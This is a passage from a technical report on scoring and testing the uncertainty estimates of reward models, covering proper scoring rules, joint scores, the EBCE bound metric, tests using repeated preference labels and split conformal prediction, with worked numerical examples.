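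The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step from 0 to 1 at Δ, and integrates the squared difference. For a normal forecast, Gneiting and Raftery give the closed form

CRPS = s × [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. It has the same unit as the reward gap, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error.

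An ensemble's CRPS can be computed without assuming a normal distribution. It is the average distance from a member's predicted gap to the true gap Δ, minus half the average distance between the predictions of two members drawn at random with replacement. If five members predict gaps of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.20 and the true gap is 1.40, the average distance to the true gap is 0.55. The average distance between members is 0.27, so the CRPS is 0.55 − 0.14 = 0.41.

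The interval score needs only the two ends of the interval, L and U. At the 90% level it is

interval score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance from Δ to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the interval contains Δ. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the multiplier is 2/α.

The multiplier of 20 makes 90% the best level to aim for. Raising the upper end by a small amount ε always adds ε to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20ε whenever the true gap lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the true gap lies above the interval 5% of the time. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 5% on each side.

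Suppose the error in the estimated gap has a standard normal distribution. An interval with a half-width of 1.645 has a width of 3.29 and an expected penalty for misses of 0.84, so its expected score is 4.13. The table compares this interval with one that is much too narrow and one that is much too wide. For the log score and the CRPS, the forecast is the normal distribution whose 90% interval has the given half-width.

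| Half-width | Coverage | Interval score | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 8.91 | 5.14 | 0.66 |
| 1.645 | 90% | 4.13 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 8.00 | 1.89 | 0.73 |

All three scores are best for the correct width, as proper scoring rules must be. The narrow interval scores far worse than the wide one on the log score but slightly better on the CRPS. A forecast with no width would have a CRPS of only 0.80 but an infinite log score. Anyone who compares reward models by CRPS alone may therefore choose a badly overconfident one.

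### Large errors and wrong centres

The scores differ most on rare large errors. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 1, raising the error from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the log score, from 51 to 201. The CRPS and the interval score about double, because they grow in proportion to the error.

The choice of scoring rule affects which interval width scores best. Suppose that 99% of errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the remaining 1% have a standard deviation of 10. Among normal forecasts, the log score is best at a standard deviation of 1.41, and the 90% interval of that forecast would cover 97% of the true gaps. The CRPS is best at a standard deviation of 1.02. The interval score is best at a half-width of 1.68, which gives exactly 90% coverage. The log score thus favors intervals that are too wide for most comparisons, because it heavily penalizes narrow forecasts on the few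 comparisons with large errors.

In Gneiting and Raftery's weather data, too, the best r was 2.41 by the log score and 1.62 by the CRPS. Part of this difference probably comes from the ensemble's size. Five members are sometimes close together by chance, and an ordinary error is then many times the spread. Even for a perfect ensemble of five with normal errors, the log score would be best at r = 1.55. For three members, no r is best, because the expected log score is infinite for every r. A tester with a small ensemble should therefore use the t distribution for the log score, as in the gold test.

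A wrong centre makes every score worse, even when the interval is wide enough to pass a coverage test. If the estimated gap has an upward bias of 1 plus standard normal error, a half-width of 1.645 gives 74% coverage and an interval score of 6.45. Increasing the half-width to 2.28 restores coverage to 90% but only lowers the score to 5.51, compared with 4.13 for a correctly centred interval.

### Better scores with worse coverage

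A proper score guarantees only that honest forecasts are best for a forecaster with given knowledge. It does not guarantee that the better of two reward models has the better intervals, since a more accurate model can afford to be overconfident:

| | Standard deviation of error | Half-width | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.645 | 90% | 4.13 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 59% | 3.13 |

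Model 2's intervals are half as wide as they should be, but its estimates are so much more accurate that it still scores better than Model 1. To separate the effect of width from that of accuracy, the tester can multiply all of a model's widths by whatever factor gives the best score. Doubling Model 2's widths improves its score from 3.13 to 2.06, so about a third of its penalty came from the wrong width. No rescaling improves Model 1's score. A single factor can correct only a uniform error in width.

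Scores should also be compared only when they are computed on the same response pairs. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a score reflects both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the cases are. For reward models, scores also depend on the reward scale. Halving the temperature of the gold labels doubles every true reward gap, and if the model's errors and interval widths also double, its CRPS and interval score double too.

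### Scoring against labels

With human labels, the tester sees only which response won. The log score of a single label is −ln of the ensemble's average probability for that label, so it is the same whether all members predict 0.7 or half predict 0.5 and half predict 0.9.

*RewardUQ* uses intervals in its ranking score, for which higher is better. It counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two rewards don't overlap. The score rises with the share of confident predictions that agree with the label and falls with the share that disagree. This score is not proper. Suppose that a reward model estimates every reward gap exactly, and that annotators choose the better response 90% of the time in half the comparisons and 55% of the time in the rest. The model's correct intervals have zero width, so every prediction is confident and the ranking score is 0.27. If the developer widens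 each reward's interval to ±0.5, the intervals overlap in the 55% comparisons and the score rises to 0.46. Overstating the model's uncertainty therefore improves the score, because the score counts annotators' randomness as the model's error.

A joint log score does better. It is −ln of the probability that the ensemble gives to several labels together. To calculate that probability, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the labels within each member, then averages over the members. Here is what the two ensembles predict for two independent labels on one comparison:

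| | A wins both | One win each | B wins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members all at 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Members at 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The split ensemble predicts more agreement between the labels because the first label is evidence about which member is right. If A wins once, the member at 0.9 is more likely to be right, which makes a second win for A more likely. The probability that A wins both is the square of the members' average probability plus the variance of their probabilities, or 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53, so the joint score depends on how much the members disagree.

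The effect is small with two labels per comparison. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 in half of such comparisons and 0.9 in the other half. The split ensemble's expected joint log score is then better by 0.018 per pair of labels, and the tester would need about 460 pairs for that advantage to reach two standard errors. With ten labels, the advantage grows to 0.49 per comparison. If the true probability is instead 0.7 in every comparison, the ensemble with all its members at 0.7 does better, by 0.017 per pair of labels.

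The labels can also come from different comparisons with linked errors, such as two that both involve quotations. But scoring a whole test set as one batch doesn't help. With thousands of labels, the best member's product is usually far larger than the others, and the joint log score then exceeds that member's own log loss by no more than the logarithm of the number of members. For ten members, that limit is 2.3 for the entire test set, however far apart the members are.

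### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, built a benchmark that evaluates joint predictions. They illustrate the idea with two coins: one known to be fair, and one that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. But over two flips, the fair coin gives each sequence a 25% chance, while the trick coin can only land heads twice or tails twice. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should therefore flip the trick coin first and stay with it if it lands heads, but forecasts for a single flip give no reason to prefer it.

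The benchmark generates random classification problems with two-dimensional inputs and two classes. For each problem, a randomly initialised network with two hidden layers of 50 units determines the true class probabilities. Each method trains on labels drawn from these probabilities, at three noise levels and several amounts of data, then predicts the labels of new inputs. The loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution of the labels to the predicted one, for one label (marginal) or ten labels together (joint). Five of the seven methods show the pattern:

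| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Marginal loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods are almost the same on accuracy, ECE and marginal loss. The plain ensemble and dropout are hardly better on joint loss than a single network, which has no spread. The ensemble with prior functions has the worst ECE in the table, but its joint loss is 25% lower than the plain ensemble's.

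A prior function is a second network with fixed random weights. Each member's output is the sum of its own prior function and a trained network. Where there is plenty of data, training cancels out the random part, and elsewhere the members' predictions still differ. Osband and colleagues found that prior functions helped most when data were scarce. Langevin sampling, which adds noise to the training steps to sample weights from an approximate posterior, did best but took orders of magnitude more computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) later reported better joint predictions with less computation from an "epinet", a small network attached to a single ordinary one.

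In another experiment, the methods had to make a series of decisions and learn from the results. Their performance correlated highly with the quality of their joint predictions, but not significantly with that of their marginal predictions. This is a good reason to measure joint loss for a reward model that will choose its own comparisons. However, the problems are tiny, and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the benchmark as a sanity check. The benchmark also draws its ground truth from a known family of random networks similar to the networks being tested, so the results may not carry over to human preferences.

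### Joint scores for reward models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied a joint score to reward models. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on Google's Gemini Pro language model and trained on human comparisons. It drew labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and two labels for the same comparison agreed about 62% of the time on average. The reward models under test used the frozen embedding of the much smaller Gemini Nano. One had a single head with two hidden layers of 128 units, and the other had an ensemble of ten such heads, each pulled towards its random starting weights.

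To score comparisons jointly, Dwaracherla and colleagues used dyadic sampling, which picks two comparisons at random and then fills the batch by drawing repeatedly from those two. Most batches therefore contain several labels for the same comparison, and a simulated annotator can supply these repeated labels without limit. Random batches would have told them little, because two comparisons picked at random from a large and varied set are usually almost unrelated, so the spread hardly affects their joint probability. A random batch would have to be very large to contain enough related comparisons.

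After training on 40,000 comparisons, the single head and the ensemble had similar marginal log loss, but the ensemble's joint log loss was much better. The paper fairly describes this as a sanity check that the uncertainty estimates are meaningful, since a single head treats repeated labels as independent and an ensemble with even a roughly suitable spread can beat it. One could test whether the spread is the right size by multiplying every member's distance from the mean gap by a factor k and finding the k that gives the best joint log loss. A best k of 2 would suggest that the members are too close together.

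Dwaracherla and colleagues also tuned a parameter that controls how diverse the heads are, trying values of 0.1, 1 and 10 and keeping the best-performing value for each way of choosing comparisons. Tuning for performance is sensible in active learning but doesn't ensure correct coverage. They knew their simulated annotator's probabilities, so they could have counted how often the ensemble's intervals contained the true values. The paper plots such an interval for a single prompt, where the true probability was 0.575.

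The ensemble was useful for choosing which pairs to label. The best strategy, double Thompson sampling, picks two ensemble members at random and compares the response that each scores highest out of 100 candidates. It matched the performance of 30,000 random pairs with about a tenth as many comparisons. Selecting the pair with the most variance in predicted preference worked well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it used labels on responses already known to be poor.

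In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 100 heads with prior functions. Their method updates the reward model and the policy continuously, and requests a label for the pair of responses with the most variance in predicted preference. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, it matched conventional RLHF trained on 200,000, though some of this gain comes from continuous updating. They measured success by how often the simulated annotator preferred the new policy's responses, which gives little information about whether the spread of the heads' predictions is the right size.

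### Why single labels cannot reward an honest spread

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss on ordinary labels can teach a network to output a distribution over probabilities with the right spread, though some researchers train networks this way. They call a distribution over outcomes first-order and a distribution over those distributions second-order, so an ensemble's set of preference probabilities is a second-order forecast.

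They consider a loss L(F, y) that depends only on the second-order forecast F and one observed label y. Suppose that the forecaster believes that the true probability p of A winning follows a distribution Q. The expected loss for reporting F is

p̄ × L(F, A) + (1 − p̄) × L(F, B),

where p̄ is the average of p under Q. The spread of Q does not appear. Whatever the loss function, the expected loss of every report is therefore the same for a forecaster who is sure that p is 0.7 as for one who thinks that it is either 0.5 or 0.9. If reporting "exactly 0.7" were the only best choice for the first forecaster, it would be the only best choice for the second as well, and the second would have to misreport. So no loss of this kind can be strictly proper.

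Bengs and colleagues prove their theorem for two classes of loss functions. Losses in the first class change almost continuously with the forecast and are lower exactly when the forecast's average probability for the observed label is higher. The second class includes losses with a penalty for concentrated forecasts, which researchers often add to prevent overly certain forecasts. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the two classes don't cover every possible loss. They also prove a similar result for numerical outcomes.

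According to the theorem, no loss in either case is proper, which seems too strong for the first case. The squared difference between the label (1 or 0) and the average probability meets the condition, and an honest report minimises its expected value. Any other report with the same average also minimises it, so the loss is proper but not strictly proper. The paper's conclusion is about strictly proper losses, and the simple argument above covers those without either condition.

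Joint scoring doesn't contradict this result, because the result assumes a single label and joint scoring uses several. With two labels that share the same p, the expected score also depends on the average of p², which together with the average of p gives the variance. With ten labels, it depends on the averages of the first ten powers of p. Two distributions that agree on all ten averages would still get the same expected score, but the variance is already a great help for checking an interval's width. Scoring against a gold reward model avoids the problem more directly. Bengs and colleagues write that a meaningful second-order loss would need observed probabilities in place of outcomes, and a gold model provides a probability for every comparison.

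One part of Bengs and colleagues' argument applies to both of these alternatives. For any one comparison, the true probability is a fixed number, so there is no true distribution Q for the forecast to match. If that number is 0.7, an ensemble with all its members at 0.7 has the best expected joint score on that comparison, even if it had too little data to justify such certainty. A spread that reflects the reward model's actual uncertainty is the best report only on average, over many comparisons about which the model has equally little information or over many problems drawn from a prior. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and requires a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the model reports.

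## What human preference labels can reveal about the bounds

Human preference data records choices rather than rewards, so a tester can't use it to count how often an interval contains the true reward gap. Knowing the true preference probability would be enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model this probability rises with the gap, so an interval for the gap contains the true gap exactly when the matching interval for the probability contains the true probability. Each label is a random draw with that probability. How precisely a tester can estimate the probability from labels depends mainly on how many annotators judged the same comparison, and in typical preference data only one did.

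### How RewardUQ scores its bounds

*RewardUQ* evaluates intervals with one label per comparison. It starts from an interval for each response's reward and takes the largest and smallest gaps that the two intervals allow:

upper bound on P(A preferred to B) = σ(upper r(A) − lower r(B))
lower bound on P(A preferred to B) = σ(lower r(A) − upper r(B)).

If A's reward is 1.00 ± 0.5 and B's is 0.15 ± 0.5, the bounds are 46% and 86%.

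To check the bounds, the paper extends the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the lower bounds into bins and penalises a bin only if the average lower bound is above the observed frequency. The result is the expected bound calibration error:

EBCE = Σ (n_b / n) × max(L_b − f_b, 0),

where n_b is the number of comparisons in bin b, n is the total, L_b is the average lower bound and f_b is how often the response won. A bin with a fifth of the comparisons, an average lower bound of 0.80 and a win rate of 75% adds 0.01. Upper bounds need no separate score. Each pair enters in both orders, and the upper bound for A is one minus the lower bound for B, so the two errors are identical.

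A second set of measures concerns confident predictions, those whose two reward intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all comparisons with a confident prediction that matches the label, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share with a confident prediction that contradicts it. With accuracy w, the ranking score is

CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw), with α = 0.2.

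A model with 80% accuracy, a CT of 60% and a CF of 8% scores 0.71 − 0.22 = 0.49. At α = 0, the score would be the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so a more accurate model could tie with a less accurate one. At α = 1, it would be CT minus CF.

The paper compares four methods:

| Method | Multiplier β | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
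| 20 small heads on a frozen network | 2 | 32 billion parameters |
| 8 low-rank adapters | not stated | 4 billion |
| 20 dropout samples | 2 | 4 billion |
| Laplace approximation for a linear head | 0.5 | 32 billion |

The base models were Qwen 3 language models and Skywork reward models, which Skywork had fine-tuned from Qwen 3 on about 26 million preference pairs. For each method and base model, the researchers tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, a data set built from AI feedback, with about 62,000 training and 1,000 validation comparisons. They discarded settings with a validation ECE above 0.05 or EBCE above 0.01 and, from the rest, kept the one with the highest ranking score. They also trained on preference sets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench.

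The Laplace head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the small heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that use a frozen network did much better when that network was already a reward model, and did worse than the adapters and dropout when it was a generic Qwen 3 model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

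Every method had an EBCE below 0.01 on the two models the paper examines in detail, Qwen 3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Across all settings, ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The exception was the ensemble of small heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter model, where EBCE rose sharply. The paper suggests that overfitting is the cause.

The methods are hard to compare because their multipliers differ. Suppose two rewards differ by 1.0 and each has a u of 0.4. The intervals don't overlap with β = 0.5, so the prediction counts as confident, but they do overlap with β = 2. Part of the Laplace head's lead could therefore come from its smaller multiplier. The filter also partly explains the low EBCE values, although it used different comparisons from the final test.

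### What a low EBCE establishes

If the bounds are 0 and 1 on every comparison, the EBCE is zero, because a lower bound of 0 can't exceed any frequency. But the ranking score penalizes such bounds, since a model that is never confident scores zero.

A more serious problem is that narrow bounds can also have an EBCE of zero when many of them exclude the true probability. Suppose every lower bound in a bin is 0.6, and the response's true probability of winning is 0.4 in half the comparisons and 0.8 in the other half. The response wins 60% of the time, so the bin adds nothing to the EBCE, although half the bounds are too high. If the true probability is instead 0.56 in 90% of the comparisons and 0.96 in the rest, the average is still 0.6, but 90% of the bounds are too high.

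Even zero-width intervals can have a low EBCE. Both bounds then equal the prediction, and because each pair enters in both orders, every overestimate has a matching underestimate, so the EBCE is exactly half the ECE. The overconfident model in the first reliability table, with an ECE of 0.040, would have an EBCE of 0.020 with zero-width intervals. Likewise, zero-width intervals around predictions with an ECE below 0.10 would have an EBCE below 0.05, so the typical limit of 0.04 is little evidence that the widths are right. The figures below 0.01 are stronger evidence, but they could come from good average predictions or from very wide bounds.

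A high EBCE is more informative than a low one. If the average lower bound in a large bin is 0.8 and the response wins 60% of the time, some of those bounds must be too high. EBCE is therefore a reasonable check for gross overconfidence, and it seems to have worked as one for the 32-billion-parameter ensemble. *RewardUQ* defines calibrated bounds by these win frequencies, so EBCE measures what the definition requires. But the paper also describes the intervals as confidence intervals for the true reward, and EBCE doesn't test whether they are.

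The difference is larger on some benchmarks. RewardBench marks one response in each pair as the better one. If nearly all competent annotators would agree with each of those labels, the true probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. Suppose they are all 0.99 or 0.01. Suppose also that a reward model picks the right response 75% of the time and always gives bounds of 0.60 and 0.85 on the probability that its favoured response wins. That response wins about 75% of the time, which is between the bounds, so the EBCE is zero. Yet no interval contains the true probability. In terms of rewards, every interval runs from 0.41 to 1.73, while the true gaps are 4.6 and −4.6. On such a benchmark, the observed frequency in a bin is approximately the model's accuracy there, so EBCE compares the bounds with that accuracy.

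*Experts Don't Cheat* cites a proof by Barber (2020) that one label per input can't show how close a prediction is to the true probability without assumptions about the true probabilities. A better score can't fully overcome this limit. If no comparison appears twice, comparisons that all have a probability of 0.5 produce the same labels as an equal mix of certain wins and certain losses that the model can't distinguish.

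### Testing an ensemble's range with single labels

Even one label per comparison can show that some sets of predictions are wrong. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, consider all weighted averages of an ensemble's predictions. For a preference, these averages fill the interval from the lowest member's probability to the highest. If every interval contains the true probability, some choice of weights reproduces the true probabilities, and the resulting predictor is calibrated. If no choice of weights gives a calibrated predictor, some intervals must exclude the true probability.

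The test has four steps:

1. Train a small network that takes an input and outputs a weight for each ensemble member. Its loss combines a proper scoring rule with an estimate of calibration error.
2. On separate test data, compute the weighted predictions and their calibration error.
3. Draw artificial labels from those predictions and recompute the error. Repeat this, for example 100 times, to learn how large the error would be by chance if the predictions were calibrated.
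4. Reject the ensemble if the actual error is above the 95th percentile of the artificial ones.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) used an earlier test with the same weights for every input. The new test lets the weights vary because different members may be right on different kinds of input. In simulations with two predictors and 400 test points, it wrongly rejected valid sets at close to the chosen rate, though sometimes more often because the network did not learn quite the best weights. With most measures of calibration error, it also detected every set that missed the truth, including those that missed it only narrowly.

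An ensemble can pass these tests even if its intervals don't contain the true probabilities. In the earlier example with quotations, every member predicts 0.70 while the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.90. That ensemble passes with zero coverage. Very wide intervals also pass. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* says that a set should contain the true probability and be as small as possible, but the tests address only the first aim. The range of an ensemble's predictions also has no nominal coverage level. Jürgens and colleagues call a set valid if it contains the truth for every input, but the range of even a perfect ensemble of five contains the true value only 67% of the time.

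On real images, the test result depended on how calibration error was measured. For one ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the p-value was 1.00 with an error based on KL divergence and 0.00 with one based on squared differences. Learned weights and a plain average of the members led to the same decision in all 24 combinations of data, network, ensemble type and error measure. Even with the extra room the intervals allowed, no ensemble passed if its average prediction had failed, so an ordinary calibration test would have shown just as much about the sets on these data.

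A tester could run this procedure on a reward-model ensemble with ordinary preference data. The tester could reasonably treat a rejection as real evidence against the ensemble's range, and a pass as very little evidence for it.

### Two labels per comparison

A second, independent label makes it possible to measure the error in the predicted probabilities. Let p be the true probability that A wins, p̂ the model's prediction, and y₁ and y₂ the two labels, each 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. The product

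(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

has an expected value of (p − p̂)², because the noise in one label is independent of the noise in the other. With a single label, the expected squared difference also includes the annotators' randomness, p(1 − p).

In the quotation example, the product is 0.09 when both annotators choose A, −0.21 when they disagree and 0.49 when both choose B. These outcomes occur 53%, 34% and 13% of the time, so the average is 0.04, the square of the true error of 0.20. This is above the ensemble's variance of zero, so two labels per comparison reveal the failure that ECE, EBCE and the test for sets all miss. About 120 comparisons are enough to put the average two standard errors above zero, but detecting a typical error of 0.05 takes about 28,000.

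*Experts Don't Cheat* uses this product to correct the widths of an existing model. For each held-out comparison, the procedure divides the product by the model's claimed variance V, or by a small minimum ε if V is smaller. The average of these ratios should be at most about 1. The tester computes an upper confidence limit γ for that average and uses the interval

p̂ ± √(γ × max(V, ε) / δ),

which contains the true probability in at least a share 1 − δ of comparisons. The guarantee needs no assumption about the true probabilities and holds even if the original model is badly calibrated. It can fail if the calibration comparisons happen to be unrepresentative, but the tester chooses how small that risk is.

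The intervals are wide because they have to work for error distributions of any shape. For 90% coverage they extend 3.16 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.64 for normal errors. If the model predicts 0.70 with a correct standard deviation of 0.20, the interval covers everything above 0.07. The confidence limit widens the intervals further. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest way to calculate γ, but with 10,000 comparisons and a minimum standard deviation of 0.05, it would add about 11 to γ and more than triple the width. The paper's own illustration used a million pairs of labels. Other methods give tighter limits, but the guarantee still requires wide intervals or many labels.

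The same paper also proposes a way to learn the variance directly. A network predicts the first label, then predicts the second with the first as an input. If its initial prediction already equals the true probability, the first label doesn't help. If it predicts a probability of 0.70 for A and raises this to 0.757 when the first label is A, the implied variance is 0.70 × (0.757 − 0.70) = 0.04. The paper proves that if a model's joint predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated, its variance is also correct in the sense of second-order calibration. This means that among comparisons the model treats alike, the variance of the true probabilities around the prediction equals the variance the model implies.

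The experiments used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with more than 50 human labels each, so the researchers knew the true probabilities closely. They also built a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels. The table compares the variance that each method claimed with its actual squared error, both summed over classes:

| Method | Claimed | Actual | Claimed (harder) | Actual (harder) |
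|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's standard deviation was too small by a factor of about 1.9 on the original images and 3.3 on the harder ones. Its variance was the same on both sets, although its squared error almost tripled on the harder one. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 on both, so a tester who looked only at ECE and the ensemble's spread would have had no sign that the second task was harder for it. These are image classifiers, but most reward-model ensembles rest on the same idea, and this is some of the clearest evidence that an ensemble can be well calibrated while its spread is much too small.

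### Several labels per comparison

With more labels, the tester can check the shape of the predicted distribution as well as its variance. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider models that output a distribution over probabilities, as an ensemble does. They call such a model higher-order calibrated if, among all comparisons given the same predicted distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. For example, if half of an ensemble's members predict 0.5 and half predict 0.9, higher-order calibration requires the true probability to be 0.5 in half of the comparisons with that prediction and 0.9 in the rest.

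Nobody observes true probabilities, so the practical version compares votes. With k labels per comparison, a model is k-th-order calibrated if the vote counts have the distribution that it predicts. For four labels, two ensembles with the same average probability make clearly different predictions:

| Votes for A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members at 0.7 | 1% | 8% | 26% | 41% | 24% |
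| Members at 0.5 and 0.9 | 3% | 13% | 21% | 27% | 36% |

The tester groups comparisons with the same or similar predictions and checks the observed counts against the predicted ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound which implies that about 1,300 comparisons per group, with four labels each, are enough to estimate the distribution of vote shares to within an average of 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

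If a model is perfectly higher-order calibrated, its intervals have correct coverage. Within each group of predictions, any range that holds 90% of the predicted distribution contains the true probability in 90% of the comparisons, so the corresponding range of reward gaps contains the true gap just as often. This is coverage over comparisons, and it is stronger than coverage on average across all groups. It is the closest that human labels come to the test with a gold reward model.

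The guarantee weakens quickly for imperfect models. Ahdritz and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions so that a shift of 0.05 in every preference probability counts as 0.10. At a distance of 0.01, the proof guarantees at least 80% coverage for a 90% range widened by 5 points on each side. But checking only k votes can add as much as 1/√k to the distance, so guaranteeing 0.01 by this route would take at least 10,000 labels per comparison, which a simulated annotator could supply but human annotators couldn't.

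The averages of p, p², up to the k-th power are much easier to estimate, and they also give intervals. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 and the true probabilities are 0.5 or 0.9. If the averages are known exactly, two labels per comparison justify a 90% interval of ±0.63, and four justify ±0.36. The smallest interval that contains both values is ±0.20, so the two extra labels remove most of the unnecessary width.

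Ahdritz and colleagues also turn an ordinary model into a higher-order one. They group inputs by the model's predictions and, for each group, output the vote shares from a calibration set. On CIFAR-10H, the resulting estimates of annotators' randomness improved as k grew, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2. But for small k, the spread of the vote shares is a poor estimate of the spread of the true probabilities. If p is 0.70 for every input, the share of four votes still has a standard deviation of 0.23.

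*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) compares sets of distributions directly. Jürgens and colleagues point out that using this method to check whether a set contains the true distribution requires a large sample of labels for the same input, which makes it impractical for most preference data.

### Preference data with repeated labels

Suitable data sets exist, though they are much smaller than those with single labels. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, with four labels per comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers, and the pool had 227 annotators in total. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons with three to five annotators each. These annotators scored each response, so *Diverging Preferences* (2024) derives each annotator's preference from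 the difference between the two scores. A few comparisons have many more votes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows a pair of summaries on which 22 annotators split 11 to 11.

Developers often discard this information. For each training comparison, *ResponseRank* picked one of MultiPref's four labels at random to imitate how developers usually collect preference data. A tester could do the same for training but keep all four labels for the test set.

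All of MultiPref could serve as the test set for a reward model trained on other data. The four labels on each comparison form six pairs, so the tester can average the product over about 63,000 pairs. If the labels were independent draws from one population, the standard error would be about 0.0008, small enough to detect a typical error of 4 percentage points in the predicted probabilities. The tester could then compare the average squared error with the ensemble's average variance, as with the ratio R in the gold test. If the tester counts a tie as half a win for each response, the product remains valid, but p then means the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie, and the reward model has to predict the same quantity.

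### Annotators with different values

All the methods for repeated labels assume that the labels for a comparison are independent draws with the same probability. This assumption can hold even when annotators have different values. Suppose half the population always prefers the longer response and the other half always prefers the shorter one. If the tester picks annotators at random for each comparison, the labels behave like fair coin flips. The true probability that a label favors the longer response is then 0.5 for the population, although it is either 0 or 1 for each individual annotator.

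Repeated labels from one annotator can't replace labels from different annotators. If one person supplies both labels in this example, the labels always agree, so a model that correctly predicts 0.5 gets a product of 0.25 every time. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model's typical error is 50 percentage points.

Deliberately mixing groups causes the opposite error. Suppose experts prefer A 90% of the time, crowdworkers prefer it 50% of the time, and the model predicts 0.70. The average product is 0.04 for a pair of expert labels or a pair of crowdworker labels, but 0.20 × (−0.20) = −0.04 for a pair with one of each. MultiPref's design gives one expert pair, one crowdworker pair and four mixed pairs per comparison, so the overall average is −0.013, which is impossible for a squared error. In less extreme cases the estimate would be positive but too low, making narrow intervals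 look better than they are.

Preference labels vary between groups of annotators. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained internal annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 comparisons, with "same quality" as a third option. The two groups gave the same answer 70% of the time and opposite answers 4.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement was about whether there was a difference at all. Some of this disagreement would also occur between two groups drawn from the same population.

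One person's preferences may not be stable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the ratings each annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM data set and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences between the prompts. But if ratings depend on mood or on what an annotator has just read, the true probability is an average over those circumstances too, and labels collected under one set of circumstances may not match it.

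A tester must therefore choose the population of labelers before calculating coverage. With MultiPref, the safest choice is to treat experts and crowdworkers as two populations, each with its own true probability, and to multiply only labels from the same group. Each group then has one usable pair of labels per comparison, which raises the smallest typical error the tester can detect from about 4 percentage points to about 6.

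## Conformal intervals and what they guarantee

Conformal prediction turns the output of any reward model into intervals with guaranteed average coverage, even if the model's own uncertainty estimates are wrong. A developer sets aside some cases with known values, measures how far the model's predictions are from them, and makes new intervals wide enough for errors of that size. The guarantee applies only to the kind of value in those held-out cases, such as gold reward gaps or ratings. Intervals built from ratings therefore cover only the next rating. Recent work extends the method to the latent reward gap using preference labels alone, though many of the resulting intervals are infinitely wide.

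### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version splits the data into a training part and a calibration part. These are the steps for a 90% interval for the rating of a response:

1. Train the reward model on the training part, then leave it unchanged.
2. For each of the n calibration responses, compute a score for how badly the prediction misses, such as the absolute difference between the rating and the prediction m.
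3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, q, where k is 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new response, use the interval m ± q.

With 19 calibration responses, k is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 points and the model predicts 6.0 for a new response, the interval runs from 4.6 to 7.4. With fewer than nine calibration responses, k is larger than n, so the interval is the whole number line.

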